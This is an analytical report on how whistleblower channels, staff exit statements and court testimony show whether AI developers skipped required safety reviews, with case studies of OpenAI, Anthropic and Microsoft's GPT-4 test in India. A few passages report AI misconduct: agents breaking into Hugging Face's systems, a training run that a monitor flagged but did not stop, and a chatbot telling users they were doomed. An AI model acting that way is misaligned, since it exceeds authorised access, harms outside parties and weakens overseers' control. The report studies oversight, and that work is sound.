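People who report concerns often never learn what happened. Soltes notes that companies typically keep the outcome to themselves, even when they dismiss someone, because they worry about lawsuits and privacy. The evaluator therefore can't tell a careful investigation that ended in a quiet reprimand from a deleted report. The company could at least say, without naming anyone, whether it investigated, whether it found a breach and whether the review has now taken place.

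People who report a concern internally and hear nothing may go elsewhere. Soltes cites figures showing that 83% of people who took allegations to the American financial markets regulator's whistleblower hotline had first raised them inside their company. This figure doesn't show that internal channels usually fail, because people who were satisfied with their company's response would have had no reason to contact the regulator.

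The board is the last safeguard inside the company when the accused is the chief executive. In ASIC's survey, 81% of companies reported on their whistleblower programme to senior management or a governance committee at set intervals. They most often gave the number of reports, and 84% also described what the reports were about. A director who reads that the company received 60 reports this quarter, mostly about workplace disputes, won't learn that one of them concerned a safety review. If management writes the summary, the accused executive may have approved it.

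### Whether busy channels prevent trouble

Stubben and Welch used NAVEX's records to compare the number of internal reports at each company with the government fines and major lawsuits that followed. More reports might predict more fines, because the company has more problems, or fewer, because managers hear of problems in time to fix them. They found that companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits, and that the amounts were smaller.

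This is the best evidence in favour of internal channels because the sample is large and the analysis uses later outcomes. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented fines, because a well-run company may both encourage reporting and break fewer rules, and the statistical controls can only partly account for that. The researchers also had no access to the text of the reports, so they could not check whether a particular complaint had prevented a lawsuit.

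Fines and lawsuits follow from misconduct that outsiders discover. A company whose staff complain internally might face fewer fines and lawsuits because it fixes more of its problems, or only because it is better at keeping them private. The second possibility is especially concerning for AI safety reviews, because a skipped review may never lead to a fine or a lawsuit anyway.

Badly designed programmes may even discourage reporting. The Journal of Accountancy summarised research in which some fraud reporting programmes made employees less willing to report, so having a channel is weak evidence that staff will use it.

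### What a low number of reports means

The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and what share of those they report. Suppose that staff at one company notice 20 problems and report 10% of them, while staff at another notice 4 and report 50%. Both companies receive two reports, so a board that sees only the number of reports can't tell that staff at the first company noticed five times as many problems.

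In ASIC's survey, 22% of companies had received no reports in a year. Most were small, but six had more than 2,500 employees. ASIC accepts that some of these companies may have few problems or may settle them informally, but advises any company with few or no reports to check whether staff know about the channel and trust it.

Other survey results suggest that trust and awareness explain much of the variation. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, those that trained staff regularly on the whistleblower programme had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 at those that gave no training. Companies of every size received more reports if they had a dedicated web page. Training and web pages don't cause misconduct, so these companies were probably hearing about a larger share of it. However, companies that invest in training may also differ in other ways, and ASIC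 did not verify the answers.

Companies where at most a quarter of reports were anonymous had a median of 0.75 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.49 at companies where more than three-quarters were anonymous. People who trust their employer may be more willing both to report and to give their names. However, each group contained only about ten companies.

Even in a healthy company, reports about safety reviews would be rare. The median organisation in NAVEX's data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, an AI developer with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year. If 0.69% of them concerned product quality and safety, as in NAVEX's data, the developer would receive about one such report every two years. If these reports arrive at random at this rate, the chance of receiving none in a given year is about 63%. A year without one would therefore be weak evidence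 that nobody had skipped a safety review.

The real rate could be higher, since an AI developer employs many people who think about safety. It could also be lower, because NAVEX leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. The median in ASIC's survey, which included companies with no reports, was only 0.22 reports per 100 employees.

### The channels at AI developers

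OpenAI has the most fully documented channel. In April 2024 it opened an Integrity Line, which it describes as a 24-hour service for employees to raise concerns anonymously. That October it published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), under which employees could go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The company prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies.

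OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026. The current version has separate sections on how OpenAI handles AI safety concerns and other misconduct. This should make it less likely that someone files a report of a missing safety test as a workplace dispute. The policy also covers reports of possible breaches of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so an evaluator at the company would not have to show that skipping a test broke the law.

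The main uncertainty is how independent the process is. Managers, human resources staff and company lawyers normally answer to the chief executive, who also makes the final decision on releasing a model. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report concerns from inside AI companies, raises this problem in a preliminary assessment of OpenAI's policy in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. AIWI found no clear separation between the reporting process and OpenAI's lawyers, human resources department and executives. It also warned that the ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise, and that OpenAI might use the confidentiality of legal advice to keep investigation results secret.

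Anthropic has a channel specifically for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to letting staff report possible breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. According to AIWI, the company uses NAVEX's system for anonymous reports, and the officer who receives them is Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Reports about the officer go to the company's president. Research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models can apparently also use the channel, which would let some outside witnesses to a safety review report breaches.

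This officer is likely to understand a report, which is an advantage over a general hotline. But the officer may have taken part in the decision being reported. Sending such cases to the president helps if the officer acted alone, but much less if the company's leaders agreed on the release. In that case, a board member from outside management would be a better recipient.

The channel's scope could also cause problems. It covers breaches of the scaling policy, while Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. An evaluator who reports that the company missed one of the scaling policy's non-binding targets may be told that there was no breach to investigate.

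In January 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta are listed in the United States, so the law requires them to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, but not about safety reviews. Without a full policy, outsiders can't check who at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would receive a report that an executive had skipped a safety review.

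None of these companies appears to have published how many safety reports it receives, how many it confirms or how many reach the board. AIWI is campaigning for AI companies to publish their policies along with evidence that the channels work. The campaign has had some success with the policies, as Anthropic has promised to publish its own. Drew suggested in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's revision could push other companies to follow.

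### How outsiders rate the channels

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, asks companies about their whistleblowing policies for its AI Safety Index. In November 2025 it asked whether the policies covered several complaints that an evaluator might have about a skipped review: breaches of the company's safety framework, pressure to lower safety standards, and misleading statements to regulators or outside testers (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Four companies answered that they protect people who report in good faith, even if those people aren't certain that anyone broke a rule. Two companies had said so in the July 2025 survey.

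Protection for honest mistakes matters because most witnesses to a safety review see only part of it. But these are the companies' own descriptions of their policies, and the policies vary in what they cover. One company that answered in July included breaches of its framework and pressure to compromise safety, but not misleading statements to outsiders. An employee there who knew that the company had falsely told a regulator it had run certain tests might have been unsure whether the policy applied.

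The index also scores companies on whether their non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise the company, leave them free to raise safety concerns. AIWI reports these scores:

| Company | Score out of 10 | Full whistleblowing policy public in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | No, but it had shared details |
| OpenAI | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 7 | No |
| Meta | 0 | No |
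| xAI | 0 | No |

Anthropic received full marks for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. A zero means that the company had disclosed no such protection, so its contracts could be better than the score suggests. OpenAI had published more than Anthropic but scored lower, which shows that openness about a policy and freedom to speak are separate matters.

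Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve safety frameworks more broadly, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and the median was zero. A company without such an executive has no obvious person to receive a technical complaint about a safety review. Some companies may have such an executive but not mention the role in their framework.

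A good score doesn't give an employee legal protection. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no enforceable rights unless the company says so, and that American employment contracts often let the employer dismiss people at will. It also cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure is weak evidence against using internal channels. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, internal reporters would make up about 90% of the cases even if internal and external reports were equally dangerous.

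## Departing staff and their public statements

An employee whose internal report leads to no action can drop the matter, take it outside the company or resign. Some who resign publish an exit statement, and in February 2026 researchers at two leading AI companies did so within days of each other. Such statements attract far more attention than hotline reports, but few of the people who write them discuss whether a particular safety review took place.

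### What leaving changes

Fear of dismissal probably keeps many insiders quiet, and people who have left no longer face it. They are also free of some everyday restraints. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Brundage left in October 2024, partly to publish more freely and be more independent.

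Other ties to a company can also discourage former staff from criticizing it. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, and a former employee who keeps them loses money if public criticism lowers their value. The stakes rise as a company prepares to sell shares to the public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing when Fortune (2026) covered an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September. Former staff may also need a reference, and because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, someone who offends one may worry about being hired by the others.

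Confidentiality duties also usually outlast the job, and they affect what departing staff say as well as whether they speak. Someone can write that a company is always in a hurry without revealing a secret, but might reveal one by writing that the testers of a particular model stopped on a Tuesday with a third of the work undone. Cautious leavers or their lawyers will therefore tend to remove the model, the date and the test, which are the details an auditor needs most, so a vague exit statement may still come from someone who knew specifics.

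Departing staff also lose access to company files, so they have to rely on memory for any relevant dates they didn't write down. They know what happened only up to their last day, so someone who leaves in March can't say whether the company finished the missing tests in April.

### Where the reasons get lost

Companies routinely hold exit interviews, usually with human resources, to ask departing staff about the job, their manager and their reasons for leaving. Some staff also write a resignation letter to colleagues, and a few publish that letter or write a separate public statement.

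Exit interviews are well timed because departing employees still remember the details and the company may still be able to act. But an employee who wants a good reference has reason to be polite, and the interviewer may be looking for problems with pay or management. For example, an evaluator might leave because the company keeps cutting safety tests short to meet launch dates. If the evaluator says that the deadlines were impossible, human resources may record the reason as "workload", and the board will not learn that safety was involved.

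A developer could fix part of this with little effort by asking everyone who leaves a safety role whether they know of a launch for which a required review was missing, unfinished or unapproved. The answers could go straight to a board member from outside management. Even a "no" would have some value as a record of what someone in a position to know said on a given date, although some people would say no to avoid trouble.

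Public statements also lose information because most people read about them second-hand, as with the coverage of David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. A Reuters story, in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), says Robinson oversaw them. The difference matters because the writer of a report might notice a gap in the test data that a supervisor would miss.

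Sometimes even the basic facts of a departure are unclear. When Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of the AI company xAI, left in February 2026, both posted friendly farewells. But according to Tech Brew (2026), Elon Musk, who runs the company, made it sound as though he had pushed them out.

### Whether departures predict trouble

Research on other industries suggests that a departure can be informative even when the person leaving gives no reason. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examined unexpected departures of independent directors, who sit on a company's board but don't work for its management. After these departures, the companies performed worse and were more likely to correct their published accounts, face a shareholder lawsuit and suffer an extreme fall in their share price.

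This might be because losing a good director harms a company, or because directors see trouble coming and leave. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at directors who had died, since a death removes a director regardless of what the director expected. If the loss itself did the damage, similar trouble should follow deaths. The evidence fitted the second explanation better, so directors seem to leave because they expect bad news.

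Most departures can be innocent even when departures are linked to a higher risk of serious trouble. In an invented example, 4% of companies face a serious lawsuit in an ordinary year, compared with 6% of those that have just lost a director unexpectedly. The risk is 50% higher, but no lawsuit follows 94 out of 100 such departures. The comparison between directors and AI staff is also loose. Directors see the accounts and have a reputation to protect if a scandal breaks, whereas a researcher may leave for a better offer or a shorter commute.

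Employees' written comments can also help predict corporate misconduct. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2022) analysed reviews that current and former employees had posted on the employer-rating website Glassdoor. They used statistical methods to find language associated with misconduct. This language helped predict misconduct in data that had not been used to identify it, even after they controlled for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. Their measure also predicted later whistleblower complaints.

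This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use staff comments as an early warning, because many small remarks about pressure or management can add up to a useful signal even if no individual reviewer accuses anyone. But Campbell and Shang could learn from a long list of known violations, and nobody has such a list for skipped safety reviews. Most AI developers are also too young to have many years of employee reviews. A similar method might identify a high-risk developer, but not which launch an auditor should examine.

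### Leavers who have to explain themselves

For a few roles, the law can require a public explanation of a departure. In the United States, a listed company must file a public notice within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices and an executive officer knows of the disagreement. The company must describe the circumstances and file any letter the director wrote about them. It must also let the director respond to its account and publish any response.

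British law puts a similar duty on auditors. Under the Companies Act 2006, an auditor who stops acting for a listed company must give the reasons in writing. The company must send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block its release, for example on the grounds that the auditor is using it to publicise defamatory claims. The auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies.

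The weakness of both rules is that people can give an empty reason. A director who resigns "to spend more time on other commitments" may never trigger the American rule. Still, the rules make silence more informative, because everyone in a role has to answer, and anyone who says there was nothing to report may have to defend that statement later.

No comparable duty covers the head of a safety team. If OpenAI or Anthropic lists its shares in the United States, the disclosure rule will apply to its directors but not to the people who run its tests. A developer could adopt a similar rule that requires people leaving a few senior safety roles to state any unresolved disagreement about whether a launch had met the company's rules. This would probably work better if the statement went to the board or a regulator first, because the details could be confidential or dangerous to publish.

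### What AI staff have said on leaving

Without such a rule, departing AI staff choose what to say, and their complaints fall into three groups. Some might say that the company skipped a specific review. Others say that the safety process is too rushed or lacks resources, and others that the company or the whole industry is heading in the wrong direction.

Only an allegation about a named review directly describes a bypass. A rushed process makes a bypass more likely, but an overworked team can still finish every required test. A company can also follow all its own rules while pursuing a very harmful strategy.

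| Person and company | Date of statement | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Short of resources, and wrong priorities |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Direction: nobody is ready for AGI |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | November 2024 | Direction and changing culture |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | January 2025 | Direction: the race between companies |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Not specified |
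| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Direction: advertising |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | October 2026 | Rushed process and weak safety culture |

None of the seven named a launch that had gone ahead without its required review.

Before Robinson, Leike comes closest to describing a problem with the process. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In posts that Fortune (2025) quotes, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and described a long disagreement with the leadership over the company's core priorities. Leike also complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. This complaint is specific and checkable, but the computing power was for long-term research, so a shortage doesn't show that anyone cut short the tests for a launch.

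Brundage's post explaining the decision, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is much milder. Brundage argued that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. Brundage called recent additions to OpenAI's board steps in the right direction and warned about cutting corners on safety without singling out OpenAI. Brundage also mentioned having already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps at the company. Brundage didn't write that the leaders hadn't listened, though some readers inferred it and may be right. An auditor would do better to ask the board what Brundage said and compare it with what the company did next.

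Campbell had worked with Brundage on readiness for AGI, on a team that OpenAI disbanded when Brundage left. In a farewell message to colleagues, Campbell wrote that some of the changes at the company over the previous year had been unsettling, and expected to do more for safe AI from outside. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, described the race to build AGI as a very risky gamble. This objection to the race would apply equally to a developer that completed every review on time.

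Sharma's letter shows how hard it can be to classify a departing employee's statement. Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic and warned that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, but wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it is to let values govern actions. A reader who already suspects Anthropic of skipping reviews could find support in that remark, but it would fit just as well with a disagreement about research priorities or private doubts about working in AI.

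The researcher Hitzig was much clearer, objecting in a New York Times essay to OpenAI's plans for advertising and to the risk that ChatGPT could manipulate its users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks neither of these dangers, so everything in the essay could be right without OpenAI having broken the framework.

Some departing staff make predictions instead of describing what happened at work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the companies were "gambling with our lives". The News International compares Coxon's forecast with that of Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Such warnings deserve to be taken seriously as expert judgment, but no audit of a company's files could confirm or refute them.

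### Robinson and the 12 launch reports

Few people were better placed than Robinson to see a missing review. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026, in an essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson's main argument is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He accepts that OpenAI has thrived this way, but argues that the method guarantees periodic failures and that these get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one human error can't cause a disaster.

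He supports this with several observations from inside the company:

- Staff were so busy "sprinting" from launch to launch that they seldom had time to consider big changes, according to quotations in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).
- He never met a colleague with experience of flying aircraft safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system to grow without collapsing.
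- OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI kept discovering more unauthorised activity.
- The industry has only coarse measures of how well a model's behaviour matches human values.

华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, reports another incident in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather sensational article that goes through the essay point by point. After OpenAI strengthened its security, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not shut it down. Staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

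The break-in and the late shutdown are serious failures, but neither is a bypass of a required review. In the Hugging Face case, the safeguards failed to contain the agents, and in the other, the alarm worked but the response was too slow. Someone may also have skipped a review before those experiments began, but the detailed accounts of the essay don't report Robinson claiming this, or accusing OpenAI of releasing any of the 12 models without the required tests, report or approval. According to The News International, Robinson thinks the problem is the culture and not a missing rule.

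Robinson named no launch that bypassed review. This is mild evidence against a blatant bypass in those 12 launches, such as a release with no safety report, since he would probably have noticed one and mentioning it would have made his case much stronger. It is weaker evidence against anything subtler. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), points out that Robinson isn't a programmer or data scientist. He led the people who turned the technical teams' findings into documents that outsiders could understand. If a technical team had tested the wrong version of a model and reported the results as normal, Robinson's office could have missed the error. Confidentiality could also have kept him from naming a launch.

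OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, notes that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. So at least one review could stop a release. This doesn't refute Robinson, who was describing years of work at OpenAI, because the company may have become more careful only after a bad summer. But Robinson's essay doesn't show that the earlier reviews were incomplete.

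His account would still help an auditor decide where to look. If staff were always rushing, the records should show that tests ended very close to release dates, or that the advisory group had little time to read the reports it received. The auditor could check this for all 12 launches, including the ones Robinson remembers as uneventful.

### People who stay and speak

Some staff talk to journalists without resigning, usually on condition of anonymity. For example, Axios's report of 24 November 2026 on fears about unreleased models included anonymous comments from current staff. Current staff can know things that former staff don't, because they still see the latest models and test results. If they reveal that the company is about to skip a review, there may be time to prevent the bypass.

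However, readers can't judge what an anonymous source was in a position to know. They can look up Robinson's job and ask what someone in it would have seen, but with an unnamed "person familiar with the matter" they have to trust that the journalist checked. Two anonymous sources may also have heard the same rumour from the same colleague. And a tester's fear about a model isn't an allegation that its review was incomplete, since the fear may come from tests that ran properly and produced alarming results.

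A few people criticise the industry under their own names while still working in it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor and OpenAI researcher, responded to Robinson by arguing that AI doesn't have the luxury aviation had of learning from painful accidents at a slower pace. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and wrote that there was a real risk people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near future. Robinson quotes that warning in his essay.

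People can evidently voice serious concerns about AI in general without leaving OpenAI, but accusing the company of skipping a particular review is probably much riskier. The week Robinson resigned, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, though Bot Mutiny mentions no connection between the two events.

### Money, grievance and accuracy

Critics often question the motives behind exit statements. A researcher may denounce a company only after its shares have made them rich, which makes leaving look like a small sacrifice. Someone who lost an argument or missed a promotion may want revenge. Others may be publicizing a book, a new employer or a political cause.

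Robinson disclosed in the essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone". 华尔街见闻 suggests that he was answering a theory that the public resignations are part of an organised campaign for regulation. In the same article, it mentions that Robinson was still advertising for a "safety transparency" editor on September 10, less than a month before he quit. That makes a plan laid long in advance less likely, although a manager who was thinking of leaving might have kept recruiting anyway.

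Being rich doesn't make a leaver's statement false, and may simply explain why they were able to speak out when a colleague with a mortgage was not. Still owning shares can even make a leaver more credible, because they are criticising a company whose success would make them richer. A grievance doesn't make a statement false either, since people may have fallen out with their managers precisely because a test was cancelled.

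A departing employee's motive matters more for some complaints than for others. If the employee says that the tests for a certain model ended three days early, an auditor can check the logs, and the motive makes little difference. A claim that the culture is broken is much harder to check, because it depends on which incidents the employee remembers and how much care they think is enough, so readers have good reason to ask about the employee's background.

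Marshall asks this about Robinson. He wanted someone with inside experience who didn't come from Silicon Valley or the circles most worried about AI catastrophe, and Robinson seemed to fit. Robinson told an interviewer that he had joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both the optimists and the pessimists, and that he could no longer dismiss the catastrophic risks. This makes it less likely that he was already convinced of those risks when he joined. Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions in his three years there, for instance in how he talked about intelligence and "rogue" behaviour. Insiders who criticise their employer can still be biased towards its views.

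Other insiders' reactions help only a little. Joshua Achiam, who spent almost nine years at OpenAI, called Robinson level-headed and agreed that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. A well-known commentator who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment as a huge success. These people disagree about whether OpenAI's method is good enough, not about whether a test was run, which a few documents might have settled.

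### The leavers who say nothing

Most people leave without a public explanation. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left that April, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at the company remained. He told Fortune (2024) that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". If his estimate is roughly right, about 14 people had left, and the public had heard from only a few of them.

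Senior staff don't always make a public statement when they leave either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly played a leading part in the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman in 2023. Sutskever left in 2024 and had not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety by January 2025, when Fortune covered Adler's exit.

A former employee may stay silent for many reasons. They may have been happy with the reviews or never have seen one. They may have signed an agreement that limits what they can say, be waiting to sell their shares, have friends at the company or just be tired. Published statements alone therefore give a distorted picture. People who publish are probably more worried than the average leaver, so their statements may make a company look worse than most of its former staff think it is. But people who know about a specific breach may have the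 strongest legal reasons to keep quiet, in which case the published statements would make the company look better than it is.

Silence from former staff offers little reassurance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer skipped a certain review. Five people who would have known about it have since left, and each would have had a one in ten chance of revealing it in public. The chance that all five would stay silent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if the developer skipped the review, and 100% if it didn't, because they would have had nothing to reveal. Hearing nothing should then lower the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 13%. This assumes that the five decided independently. If the same contract had kept all of them quiet whatever they knew, their silence would carry no information and the estimate should stay at 20%.

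A board or regulator investigating a launch could contact everyone who had worked on its review and since left, and ask them all the same questions, instead of waiting for people to come forward. It would then hear from people who were content or tired as well as those who were angry. This would work only if the former staff were free to answer.

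## Claims that a particular safety review was skipped or cut short

Most departing staff complain about culture or strategy, but a few insiders have alleged that the review of a particular model was missing or rushed. The three best-documented claims concern versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The earliest is about a public test by Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner at the time, and the other two are about OpenAI's own launches. None became public in time to affect the release.

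### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes how the two companies reviewed those models. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model was first released or used in another product. The board's procedures date from 2021, and GPT-4 was one of the models it reviewed.

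In 2022, before GPT-4's official release, Microsoft let people in India use the model through its search engine, Bing. Several insiders say it did so without waiting for the board. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, raised the matter in the *New York Times* in June 2024. It was his only specific complaint in the article, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, and it concerned what "some employees believed". He had worked on governance at OpenAI, so he was probably passing on what colleagues had told him.

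Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied to the *New York Times* that the tests in India had involved GPT-4. The *New Yorker* published its investigation in April 2026, and according to Madhyamam, Microsoft then confirmed that they had. If that timing is right, anyone who believed the denial would have been wrong about the central fact for almost two years.

Microsoft's confirmation establishes which model it tested, but the evidence that the approval was missing comes from people at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the company's AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated it (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, also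 says the test lacked the safety board's approval. It adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test, and that one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard of it informally after a board meeting.

These accounts agree, but Kokotajlo, Campbell and McCauley could all have heard the story from the same few colleagues. It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that the company's leadership didn't learn of it at the time, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from more junior staff.

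There is also some doubt about whether the rule covered a trial in one country, which Microsoft might have regarded as part of testing the product and not as its "first release". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023 that a perfect product can't be built in a lab and that you have to "test it with people". But a review held after members of the public have used the model can't protect them, and Microsoft denied using the model and doesn't seem to have argued that the rule exempted such trials.

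This is probably the best-supported example of an actual bypass at a leading AI company. The board's records could settle whether it happened, since they should show the date the board approved GPT-4. Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the review doesn't help, because it would be true whether the review came before or after the test in India.

Customers noticed a problem long before any insider spoke publicly. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those journalists got from the new Bing in February 2023.

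Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. According to Semafor, the forum's customer service representative seemed to have no idea what the complaints were about. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, later said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no negative feedback of this type, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

The complaints were a kind of tip, and they reached the company while the chatbot was still in testing. But the users could see only the chatbot's behaviour. They couldn't know that a safety board existed, let alone whether it had approved the model, so it took insiders to connect the strange chatbot in India with a missing approval. The complaints also don't prove that GPT-4 produced those replies, since Sydney had been running for a long time and Microsoft may have changed the model behind it.

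### What OpenAI's directors heard about approvals

Hagey's book describes a related problem with GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

This claim is easy to check, because the safety board either approved the other two enhancements or didn't. Those two bypassed the review only if OpenAI released them before the board approved them. If OpenAI held them back until then, the directors received wrong information but the control worked. Hagey's account, at least in summary, supports only the claim about what the directors heard.

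### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The dispute is over whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review it. Reports of the trial where the evidence emerged describe the board as OpenAI's own, but it seems to be the same board that Microsoft calls joint.

The sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

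Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the launch, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*).

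Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. According to the website AI Directory, she then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

In a separate deposition, McCauley named the model as GPT-4 Turbo and said Altman had been dishonest about its launch, according to a trial report on the site Sarkari Forms. She too said he had wrongly cited the legal department. The two witnesses appear to be describing the same episode, though McCauley, as an outside director, probably knew of it only from others.

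Murati was in a much better position because she took part in both conversations, and lying about them under oath would have been a crime. However, she couldn't know what Kwon had told Altman. A lawyer might have said that an upgrade of an approved model might not need a full review, and Altman might have taken that as a yes. Murati observed the mismatch between the two accounts, but her "no" was a judgment about Altman's honesty. She also now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she may have a commercial interest in the matter.

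Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, made the stronger allegation that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Molo put this to Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who answered that a board can't accept such conduct. The answer is not evidence of what happened, because Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove.

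Molo's version conflicts with Murati's, assuming that both refer to the same model. If Murati sent the model through the safety board, OpenAI didn't skip the review. The remaining accusation is that the chief executive gave a false reason for skipping it, which would be an attempted management override. The review may also have begun but not finished by the launch. The safety board's records would show which version is right.

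OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may well be why Musk sued, but it has no bearing on what OpenAI's lawyers had said about the model. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility when he testified.

If Murati's account is right, an auditor would have had almost no chance of discovering this attempt from the review files, because the file for GPT-4 Turbo would contain a completed review. The only traces would be in people's memories and perhaps in a few messages between Murati, Altman and Kwon. Murati prevented the bypass by asking the lawyer whether the claim was true. Other companies could add the same check by requiring anyone who claims an exemption from a review to attach the lawyer's written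 opinion.

Murati gave this account in answer to lawyers' questions, about two and a half years after the launch. She hadn't volunteered it in an exit statement when she left OpenAI in 2024.

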